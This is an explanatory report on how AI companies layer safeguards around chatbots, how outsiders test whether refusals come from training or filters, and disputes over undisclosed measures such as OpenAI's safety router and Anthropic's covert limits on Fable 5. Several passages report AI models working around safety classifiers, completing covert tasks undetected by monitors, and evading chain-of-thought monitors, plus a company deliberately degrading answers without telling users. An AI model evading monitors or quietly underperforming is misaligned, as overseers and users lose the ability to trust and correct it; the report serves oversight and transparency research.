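# Undisclosed AI safety practices and the public disputes they leave unsettled

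## What makes a chatbot's answer safe, and what do companies claim about it?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large language model and the software a company runs around it. The model is a program that produces text piece by piece. It uses billions of numbers, called weights, which the company set by training the model on a very large body of writing. A model that can explain a vaccine to a student can also help with dangerous work, so the companies that sell access to these models take measures against misuse and tell the public how well the measures work. A safety claim is a company's public statement that a model is safe or dangerous in some respect, or that a protective measure works.

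Most safety claims appear in a system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Safeguards are all the protective measures around a model, from blocking software to account limits. System cards are long but can be incomplete. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put the one for those two Anthropic models at 319 pages. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on safeguards is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI considers the report's remaining details unsuitable for publication. An outsider can read a whole system card and learn that a company uses half a dozen protective measures without learning which of them produced a particular answer.

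### The path of one request

Suppose a person asks a chatbot to write a program that locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays. Several things happen between that request and the chatbot's response. The details differ from product to product, but OpenAI and Anthropic have described enough of them in their 2026 documents to trace what happens to the request.

The first check is on the account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it switches on for accounts it assesses as higher risk. It also runs a trusted access programme that gives vetted security researchers help the standard settings block. Anthropic makes a similar division by offering one underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology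 safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. The person asking about the hospital sees none of this sorting, except perhaps an invitation to apply for trusted access.

The system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's message and that the user usually never sees, can also have a large effect on safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results for the same model with and without one. When Anthropic put harmful requests in seven languages to the model alone, 94.67% of the responses gave no help with the harm. On claude.ai, the company's consumer site, with a nearly final system prompt, the figure rose to 99.53%, so failures fell from about one in 19 to about one in 200. Anthropic graded these responses strictly, and many of the failures discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail. Wrongful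 refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34% with the system prompt. Fable 5.1 scored lowest of the five Anthropic models compared without a system prompt, but on claude.ai it came within a hundredth of a percentage point of the best.

A filter also checks the request. This is separate software, often a smaller model called a classifier, that can block requests or answers. Both companies run a quick check on everything and a careful check on whatever the quick one flags. In Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic for signs of cybersecurity work. The probe is a small detector that reads the numbers the main model computes while processing text, so it works only once the model has started processing the message. A separate language model then checks flagged traffic, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. OpenAI's first stage sorts messages by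 topic. Its second, which the company calls a safety reasoner, classifies responses by type of threat and blocks the high-risk ones. These filters would presumably block a request for ransomware. Anthropic admits that its classifiers will also keep blocking some benign uses because it chose a wide safety margin.

Instead of blocking a flagged request, a company can route it, which means passing it to a different model from the one the user selected. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, requests to Fable 5.1 that the classifiers flag go to Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, and the user reads that model's reply. The classifiers fired so consistently in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that the company says Fable 5.1 performs nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Mowshowitz wrote that with Fable 5 a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" led to the same switch. Users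 may not learn that a safeguard has intervened. Anthropic's first *System Card* for Fable 5 described one safeguard, against requests for help in building frontier language models, that "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic later replaced it with a switch to an Opus model.

If nothing has intervened so far, the answer depends on safety training, which changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests or behaves as its developer intended. OpenAI trained Astra not to produce biological, chemical or cybersecurity content that the company's policies forbid, and included hostile prompts in the training so that Astra would still refuse under pressure. The user sees an ordinary reply that declines the request or answers only the harmless part of it.

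The terms "data filtering" and "filter" are easily confused. Data filtering removes material from the training data before the model learns from it, so it affects what the model can do at all. Anthropic used it for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI used it for Astra, partly to reduce personal information. A filter in the sense above acts only during use, and switching it off leaves the underlying model unchanged. Safety training changes the model's weights, so a company has to keep a separate version to see what the model does without it. Anthropic calls this version "helpful-only".

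A filter can stop an answer while it is still appearing on the screen. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs classifiers on Astra's internal computations as it writes. If they detect signs that harmful text may be coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then resumes or ends it. In a comment under Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Kaj Sotala described asking Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The answer broke off in the middle of a sentence about "biological monitoring", and the chat closed. Sotala guessed that the setting's genetically engineered characters had set off a bioengineering filter. He wrote that Opus had shut down the chat, but another reader pointed out that the filter had done it. Opus can also end a conversation, but it warns the user first,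 doesn't stop mid-reply, and the user sees a different notice.

Checks continue after the conversation. OpenAI can send accounts that cross defined risk thresholds to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer, and may then restrict, suspend or ban them. The person who asked about the hospital might notice nothing that day and lose the account later. A newer kind of monitoring checks the model's conduct instead of the user's. When Astra works as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, a monitor examines its actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. The monitor runs during the work and can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

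### Four kinds of safety claim

Stein-Perlman distinguishes two ways to show that an AI system is safe. One is to show that it lacks dangerous capabilities, and the other is to show that it is safe even if it has them. Until the spring of 2025, companies relied on the first. Then, within a few months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all announced that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and argued that safeguards made them safe. The system cards of 2026 contain both arguments, and the second now consists of separate claims about training, blocking and detection.

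**The model lacks the dangerous ability.** Companies can still make this claim mainly about the highest levels of ability. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It says the model does not reach the next threshold, CB-2, at which a model could replace the scarce specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. Refusals are not evidence that a model lacks an ability, because it may refuse to do something it can do. Testing for the ability requires a version that does not refuse and skilled people who try hard to get good work out of it. Anthropic generally gave experts a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 and had them rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert in Anthropic's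 tests has yet given a model a 4.

Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the next version also fell short of CB-2, but asked what higher score would have crossed the line. The objection matters because, without a figure fixed in advance, the company judges each new score after seeing it. Companies also report that models have crossed a threshold. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

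**The model was trained to refuse.** A test of this claim should remove every other safeguard and use prompts that were not in the training data. OpenAI tested Astra without its production safeguards on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Half came from an attacking program whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data. Astra refused 98.2% of the most severe biological jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3%. The gap somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because the attacking programs had aimed the prompts at earlier models.

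A single percentage also doesn't show how the risk grows with repeated attempts. In a harder test, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting unsafe help, the model would pass a test of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A model that refused everything would pass every test of refusal, so the company also has to report how often the model answers harmless requests. Astra answered slightly fewer harmless biology requests than Sol did.

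Refusal rates do not always improve from one model to the next. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model, working as an agent with only its training and no production safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. In the same summary, Anthropic rates the cybersecurity safeguards it released with Opus 5.5 as about as robust as those on Fable 5.1.

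**Some companies claim that their safeguards stop misuse.** For example, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak technique behind US export controls "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers only one known technique. To support a general claim, a company would need to test the whole system, as users encounter it, against many techniques and report how often it wrongly blocks requests. It would also need to show that the filters are always on, which Stein-Perlman found unclear for some companies in 2025.

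SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's safeguarded configuration on a wider set of requests. SecureBio, rather than the company making the claim, decided which requests the system should refuse. The system refused 82.9% of these and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for Sol. These results are not comparable with the 99% for Fable 5, because that figure concerns another company's model and another kind of test. SecureBio has also noted that answers short of a refusal vary a good deal in risk.

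**One claim is that the company would notice if something went wrong.** In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and describes in detail how it monitors their use inside the company, including the monitoring's limitations. The cases that monitoring catches are, on their own, weak evidence for this kind of claim. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers, or breaking similar rules, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it covered, but nobody can calculate from that figure how many cases it missed.

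A better test is to plant misbehaviour deliberately and count how much goes undetected. In one such test, LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 completed covert tasks without detection 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and could evade monitors of its chain of thought when testers told it to. OpenAI also does not run its new monitor on Astra in one of its programming interfaces because, it says, the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there.

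### Whether a system is safe, and what makes it safe

Companies tend to make these claims together. Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI listed refusal training, protections against misuse and monitoring in a single sentence. Whether a system is safe and what makes it safe are separate questions. The first depends on how often the whole system, as people actually use it, gives harmful help or does harm. The second is about causes, which may be a missing ability, safety training, a system prompt, a filter, or a limit on who gets access.

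In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued that companies should test every model twice, before and after adding safety measures. They tested four models, using realistic dangerous requests to measure compliance. Because they had no access to the versions without safeguards, they estimated knowledge with harmless chemistry questions. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests. But o1 answered 70 to 75% of the knowledge questions correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 45%, so a failure of o1's protections would have released more knowledge. Answers alone seldom reveal which layer of protection produced a refusal, so what those protections consisted of is a separate question.

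Whether a chatbot's safety comes from training or from filters also determines whether it remains when someone else obtains the model. Stein-Perlman points out that whoever holds a model's weights controls what other software runs with them. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a thief who took either would have the same model, with its safety training but without the filters that Anthropic added before offering Fable to everyone.

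## Can an outsider tell a trained refusal from a filtered one?

Most people who want to check a safety claim have only black-box access, meaning they can only send requests and read answers. They can count how often a system refuses, but the count does not show how many refusals come from safety training and how many from a filter. A small invented example shows why.

System A is a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and has no filter. System B's model refuses 60%, and its filter stops 97.5% of the rest. Out of 100 harmful requests, B's model would answer 40 and the filter stops 39 of those, so B blocks 99%, just like A. Without its filter, B would fail on 40% of harmful requests.

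More generally, if a model refuses a share *r* of harmful requests and a filter stops a share *f* of the rest, the share that gets a harmful answer is (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*). An outsider can measure that product but not *r* and *f* separately. Systems C and D below would give the same measurement.

| System | Model refuses | Filter stops, of the rest | Blocked in total | Harmful requests answered with the filter off |
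|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | no filter | 99% | 1% |
| B | 60% | 97.5% | 99% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 99% | 10% |
| D | 0% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Sending more requests doesn't help distinguish the systems. With ten thousand requests, an outsider could measure each system's failure rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, and the four estimates would still agree. Statisticians call such systems observationally equivalent.

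The example's most important assumption is that a refusal looks the same whichever part of the system produced it, with the same wording, the same delay and no code that reveals its source. The example also assumes that all the systems face the same requests. If A and B failed on different ones, an outsider could tell that they were different systems, but not which one had the filter. The 97.5% is the filter's success rate on requests that have already got past the model. A rate measured on all harmful requests could overstate that success, because wording that fools the model may also fool the filter.

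### When the difference matters

While the filter is on, A and B give users of the company's own app the same protection. But someone who obtains the weights, through publication or theft, doesn't get the filter. Their copy of A answers one harmful request in a hundred, and a copy of B answers forty.

Those figures describe the model only as it left the company. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that safety training is not a removable filter on a neutral core, because it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Anyone who has the weights can change them further by training the model again.

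Other companies may also build products on the same model. Those products inherit trained behaviour through the weights, but they have a filter only if someone adds one. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some models Japanese companies had made by retraining Chinese ones still followed Chinese political orthodoxy. Such persistence would be welcome in a safety refusal, but the Japanese customers had probably not asked for it here.

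The developer's own staff may use the model without the public filters too. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that this happened in the intrusions by OpenAI and Anthropic models that came to light in July 2026. Without those filters, the relevant figure is B's 60%, which the public has never seen.

### Blocks that show on the screen

Real refusals often differ, and an outsider can learn something from the differences. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied the websites of five chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. During one week in March 2025, they used a program to enter 80 politically sensitive questions, each in English and two forms of written Chinese, and repeat the whole set five times. They recorded both what appeared on the screen and the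 data each service sent to the browser. These filters look for political content, which Chinese law requires the companies to restrict, rather than for weapons content, but a safety filter can sit at the same points in a service.

Some filters blocked a question before the model had written anything. Others let the model answer and then removed the text from the screen. Withdrawn text is the most useful evidence an outsider gets, because it shows that the model itself did not refuse. If B's filter withdrew answers, a tester would see 39 answers in every 100 start and disappear, and could work out that the model itself refuses only 60. A blocked question proves that a filter exists, but doesn't show whether the model would have refused anyway.

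The screen did not always show whether the model had refused or a filter had blocked the reply. DeepSeek's reply to a blocked question carried no warning and could pass for a refusal by the model. Ablove and colleagues had to read the network traffic, where they found a code that gave a content filter as the reason for stopping. Doubao sent no such code, and its apology looked like an ordinary reply apart from a pop-up notice suggesting another subject. These traces depend on how a company built its website, and an update can remove them.

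Repeating a question can also help distinguish the two. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question outright, it did so in all five runs. The filters on answers were less consistent: counting each service separately, 349 questions lost an answer at least once, but only 29 lost it every time. A model words its answer differently on each run, and a filter on answers reacts to the wording. If a question sometimes gets a full answer and sometimes loses it halfway, that therefore suggests a filter. A refusal on every run could come from either, since a well-trained model can also refuse every time.

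A company occasionally offers its filter as a separate product. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes ChatGPT's website as a two-part system, in which users see an answer only if the model writes it and OpenAI's moderation software does not flag it. Developers can call that software directly, so the researchers could track its results separately from the model's. This works only while the website uses the same version that developers can call. It cannot work for a probe like the one in Fable 5.1, because the probe needs the model's internal numbers as input.

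### Do two services run the same model?

If an outsider could show that a filtered service and an unfiltered one run the same model, any difference in their refusals would have to come from the software around the model. Researchers have built statistical tests for whether two services run the same model, mostly to catch sellers who substitute a cheaper model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to a reference copy of a model and to the service under test. They collect several completions of each prompt, because a model rarely writes the same thing twice. Then they compare completions in pairs and count the positions at which both have the same token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the two sources run the same model, a pair with one completion from each should match about as well as a pair from a single source. The test measures the gap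 with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = (average match within the reference) + (average match within the service) − 2 × (average match between them)

Suppose completions match at 12 positions on average within each source, but at only 9 between the two. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether chance could produce a 6, the tester can shuffle the completions between the two piles many times and recalculate. If hardly any shuffles give a result that large, the services differ.

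In simulations using about ten completions of each of 25 Wikipedia snippets, the test detected altered models with a median success rate of 77.4%, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. The alterations included watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The test often missed the mildest form of quantization. It also detected further training more than half the time, even after one pass through a thousand examples of computer code, although the test prompts had nothing to do with code. So new safety training might well detectably change a model's answers on harmless subjects.

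Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024, that sold access to Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had published, some by as much as a different model would have. Each test cost less than a dollar, so any user could afford to run one.

For refusals, though, the choice of prompts creates a problem. A snippet of Wikipedia will not set off a filter against weapons requests, so a tester could add such a filter to one copy of system A and find no difference between that copy and the original on Wikipedia snippets. Harmful prompts would reveal a difference, but would not show whether retraining or a filter had caused it.

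The test is also weaker when a provider wants to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that if a provider used a quantized copy for only a fifth of requests, the test reported a swap about as often as it would for an honest provider. Routing creates the same kind of mixture. A company that sends only flagged requests to another model would presumably replace far fewer than a fifth of the answers to ordinary test prompts. The test can also report a swap that never happened, because the same model can produce noticeably different text when different companies' software runs it. Some of the 11 Llama services may have differed for that reason.

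Other methods did no better on text alone. Software that had told different models apart about 98% of the time in earlier work did no better than chance at distinguishing originals from quantized copies. Asking a model to identify itself produced, at best, the name of its model family. Quantization hardly changed scores on standard benchmarks. The largest Llama model that Cai and colleagues tested scored 78.2% on one of them, and its quantized copy scored 77.8%.

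The strongest software method used log probabilities, which some services return to show how likely the model was to produce each token. In March 2025 OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and Anthropic returned none. The method also needs a reference copy of the weights, so it can't be used on models whose weights the company keeps private. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method reliably catches a determined provider.

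Newer work has mostly improved methods for checking resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three unofficial sellers of access to well-known models, with the official service as the reference. The test flagged one seller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini on mathematics and science questions. According to the study, a pass does not certify a seller, because the test covers only the answers it sampled. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers 16 models from ten families and also estimates what share of requests a reseller diverts to a substitute, but it still needs a fingerprint of the genuine service. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) needs no reference, but it examines how much reasoning effort a service puts into an answer.

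For a closed model, the usual reference is the company's own service. An outsider can detect a change by comparing a reseller's answers with the company's, or the company's answers today with last month's. These comparisons can't show what the filter contributes because neither includes the model without it.

### What open weights revealed about DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose R1 model became a worldwide success in January 2025. The company ran R1 in its own app and also published the weights, so researchers could study the model with and without DeepSeek's software around it. The dispute was about political censorship rather than safety, but it raised the same question of whether the refusals came from the model or from the software around it.

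DeepSeek's app seemed to show that a filter was blocking R1's answers. In *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (2025) describes asking R1 about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. R1 began to write about the 1989 massacre, but then the text disappeared and was replaced by "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." Meyer also tried a small version on a laptop, away from DeepSeek's servers. It answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs but refused to discuss whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad.

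*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reported that the censorship appeared to be absent when the model ran locally. That would suggest the censorship was all in the app only if the local model was the full R1, which is too large for a laptop. The small versions, as Meyer explained, were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained to reproduce some of R1's abilities.

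Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tested R1 itself. They gathered questions on subjects that Chinese censors suppress and removed any that other companies' models treated as unsafe. R1 censored 10,030 of the remaining questions, which became their dataset. To measure how common the censorship was, they needed questions that hadn't been selected because R1 censored them, so they wrote 30 new ones on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 topics, and more than nine in ten on 86. The censorship persisted when people ran R1 privately, without the app's filter, so it must have been in the weights.

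Trained censorship also looked different from a block. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in these 10,030 cases it left the reasoning empty. It then gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of them and openly refused in only 2.7%, so anyone counting refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. When the researchers translated the same questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese but 61.2% in Farsi.

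The small versions censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 questions, which explains why the one on Meyer's laptop answered so freely. They were trained on R1's output but picked up little of its censorship. Naseh and colleagues showed that a little deliberate training can restore that censorship. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples, and the resulting small model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the change. But the censorship spread to other political topics, and the model began to skip its reasoning on unrelated questions.

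DeepSeek's general-purpose model, V3, censored 13.4% of the questions that R1 had censored. Naseh and colleagues ran V3 through Microsoft's cloud service. This test is less conclusive than one on a private machine because a host can add its own filters. But nearly all the censored replies were stock answers favourable to China, which a filter that only blocks text would not have produced.

In DeepSeek's own web service, V3 had a filter. Ablove and colleagues found that the service blocked 88 of their 240 questions at least once, counting each language separately. About 62% of the blocks hit the answer rather than the question, and in those cases the browser had, on average, received almost a full reply's length of text before the filter withdrew it. The published weights contain no such filter. On these questions, V3 in the web service behaved like system B, while R1 was closer to system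 A on the sensitive topics it was tested on. The two studies used different questions, so subtracting 13.4% from 88 in 240 would not give the filter's share.

Studies that used only DeepSeek's hosted service had a harder time telling training from filtering. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, sent 646 sensitive topics in Chinese to R1 through DeepSeek's programming interface, which lets software use the model without the app. Four topics returned an error message and eight an empty reply, which looks like filtering. For another 72, R1 mentioned the topic in its reasoning, but its final answer contained none of the topic's key words. Twenty harmless topics produced none of these results. The researchers had asked whether training or outside moderation was the main cause, and the 72 evasive answers could have come from either. DeepSeek had not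 disclosed whether anything intervened between the reasoning and the answer.

Qiu and colleagues counted 84 cases out of 646, far fewer than the results of Naseh and colleagues would suggest, but the two teams counted different things. If an answer gave the official line and repeated the words of the question, Naseh and colleagues would count it as censorship, while Qiu and colleagues could miss it.

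In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 political questions, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o never refused. About another 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not establish that regulation caused the gap. It also wasn't designed to distinguish the effects of training from those of filters.

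The US standards agency NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. For DeepSeek's V3.1, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates as 5% of English responses and 12% of Chinese ones, against 2 to 3% for the American models. The article infers, as Naseh and colleagues did, that since the weights run locally, the pattern appears to be in the model and not in an external filter.

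Meyer watched R1 start to describe the massacre in the app, but Naseh and colleagues give a question about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square as an example of one R1 refuses. The difference may come from the exact wording of the questions, from randomness in the model's answers, or from DeepSeek running a slightly different version in the app. Testing the published weights can't rule out the last explanation, because it doesn't prove that the company's own service uses them.

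### Why closed models do not allow the same test

Outsiders cannot repeat this comparison with OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable 5.1. It depended on running R1 on a machine without DeepSeek's software, and only the company behind a closed model, or someone it trusts with the weights, can run the model that way.

Testing a model with the filter switched off requires the company's cooperation. The nearest substitute is to compare the company's app with its programming interface, where fewer filters may be running. If the app refuses more often, the cause could be a filter, a system prompt or a different version of the model. If they refuse equally often, both may have the same filter. The company decides what runs in each, and DeepSeek's programming interface also had filtering, since Qiu and colleagues received their four error messages there.

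## What happened when users discovered safety measures they had not been told about?

Users of closed models notice when a chatbot behaves oddly, and they compare results with one another. Three of the four disputes below, which run from late 2024 to late 2026, began that way, and the fourth began when somebody read a long document closely.

### The name ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, people found that ChatGPT broke off with an error message when asked about "David Mayer". SiliconANGLE's *Who is David Mayer?* (2024) identified him as David Mayer de Rothschild, an heir to the banking family's fortune. The Rothschilds have figured in antisemitic conspiracy theories since the nineteenth century, and new ones soon spread to explain why ChatGPT would not name him. Information about him was still easy to find through Google, so the block would not have hidden him.

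The error message suggests that separate software was reacting to a particular string of letters. A model that has learned to avoid a subject still writes some kind of reply, as DeepSeek's R1 did, but here the whole exchange crashed. Users who suspected a hidden block were at least right that one existed.

The Rothschild theory did not fit well with the other names that users tried. ChatGPT also failed on Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza, none of whom has an obvious link to the family. But Hood, an Australian mayor, had taken legal steps against OpenAI because ChatGPT linked him to bribery that he had helped to expose. Scorza, who works for an Italian regulator, had publicly explained how people in the European Union could ask OpenAI to keep their personal data out of ChatGPT's answers. TechCrunch suggested that the people whose names caused failures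 might have asked for some information about them to be forgotten.

That explanation is more mundane and fits the names better, but a more sinister one also fit them. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor on the list, had warned about the dangers of AI. SiliconANGLE thought the names increased the likelihood of two very different possibilities, that OpenAI was being "malicious or overly cautious".

OpenAI had not commented publicly when that article appeared on 2 December. Soon afterwards, it said that one of its tools had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake. This confirmed that the filter existed but did not explain how the name had got into it. Outsiders still could not check whether the cause was a privacy request, a complaint from some other David Mayer or a simple error.

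### The stricter model behind GPT-4o

The second dispute involved GPT-4o, a model many people had grown fond of. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, an update in the spring of 2025 made GPT-4o so flattering that it would affirm destructive feelings, including suicidal ones, and OpenAI withdrew the update. When GPT-5 came out, people attached to GPT-4o complained that the new model was cold. On 27 September 2025, users reported that ChatGPT was routing some of their messages.

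Users could see which model had produced each ChatGPT reply because the data behind the reply included the model's name. For some messages the name was "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) went through 48 exchanges to see what triggered the switch. Lex, a user who had named ChatGPT's persona Nexus, found that "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model, although both messages asked for the same task and neither expressed distress.

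The comparison is good but small. The two messages differ in both the praise and the name, and they came at different points in one person's conversations. Lex's tests also used GPT-5, while much of the anger came from people who had chosen GPT-4o. The tests show that routing happened and that it could affect harmless messages, but they don't show what share of harmless messages it affected. Lex therefore went too far in calling the evidence of a contradiction with OpenAI's public statements "irrefutable".

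Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the routing within about a day. In a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), he said OpenAI had begun testing a system that could move a conversation on "sensitive and emotional topics" to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to take more care. The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

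Turley also wrote "As we previously mentioned", and OpenAI had indeed announced routing in a blog post on 2 September, more than three weeks before users found it. Lex cites the post, despite the word "undisclosed" in the title. The complaint is that the post described a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", while the router also rerouted messages that expressed affection or asked about the chatbot's persona. The Decoder likewise read Turley's statement as an extension of the September announcement. On that reading, OpenAI had disclosed that it would route some conversations, but it routed more kinds than it had described. OpenAI also didn't notify users when it switched models.

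Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* describes paying users who accused the company of secretly moving them to inferior models, including one who called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". Others found the routing patronising, or thought OpenAI was applying rules meant for children to everyone. Lex suggested that customers might have a claim under Australian consumer law because they had received a different product from the one they selected. That argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's motive, and it was stronger because users couldn't turn the routing off.

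Whether the safety model was worse depends on what a person wanted from it. Someone in a crisis might be better off with it, but someone enjoying a role-play probably would not. OpenAI's statement included no figures for how often the router switched models or did so wrongly. The offer to name the active model on request was also of limited help, because a user had to suspect a switch before asking and then trust the chatbot's answer without independent proof.

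### Claude Fable 5's invisible limits

In the third dispute, Anthropic disclosed the measure on the day it took effect, 9 June 2026, in the system card for its newly released model, Fable 5. Within hours, readers were sharing the paragraph that described it. Without telling users, Fable 5 would give weaker answers than it could to requests for help with work on frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure for training them or designing AI chips. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) credited the blogger Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the measure, and believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention of this kind.

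Anthropic named three methods in the paragraph. It could modify the prompt, so the model worked from something other than what the user had typed. It could use steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Or it could apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights. With all three, unlike with a refusal or a switch to another model, the user receives what looks like Fable 5's best effort. In another passage, quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic said it expected little other effect on the model's behaviour and that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

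Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For those organisations, the effect might not have been negligible. If they sent 1% of all traffic, and nearly all the affected requests were theirs, the limits would have weakened the responses to about 3% of their requests. If they sent only 0.1% of traffic, the share would be about 30%. Anthropic's two figures aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

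Anthropic had itself described the mechanism, so people argued about the company's motive. Goldman (2026) collected the reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company "anti-science". Some critics were safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

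Anthropic backed down in about a day. Its developer account announced that flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 and that users would see this every time it happened (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and apologised. On 11 June Anthropic amended the system card and listed the changes at the front.

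Anthropic apologised for making the limits invisible but kept the limits themselves. In the revised card, it justifies them by the risk of speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards, though it admits it is uncertain how severe that risk is. It also notes that using Claude to develop competing models already breaks its terms of service. A spokesperson also cited national security to Fortune (2026), saying the limits would, for example, keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips.

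A reader who suspected a commercial motive could find some support in the card itself, where a heading in the chapter on the model's welfare still refers to "the initial version of our competitive use safeguards". The safety reason could also be true, since a company can want to slow its rivals for both safety and commercial reasons. But no document about the safeguard could show which reason mattered more, and the critics and Anthropic could go on reading the same paragraph differently.

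Nobody outside Anthropic could check the 0.03% figure either. Weakened answers were not marked, so people who used Fable 5 for AI research in its first days cannot identify which answers Anthropic had limited.

### Did Claude sabotage its customers' code?

Anthropic took a different approach with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. In the launch post, quoted in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026), Anthropic said it had held back some AI research skills during training, so that the model performed at about the level of Opus 5.5 in areas such as kernel optimisation (tuning the small programs that run on AI chips). It also said that it did not alter these abilities while people were using the model, and that a small set of topics led to a visible switch to an Opus model.

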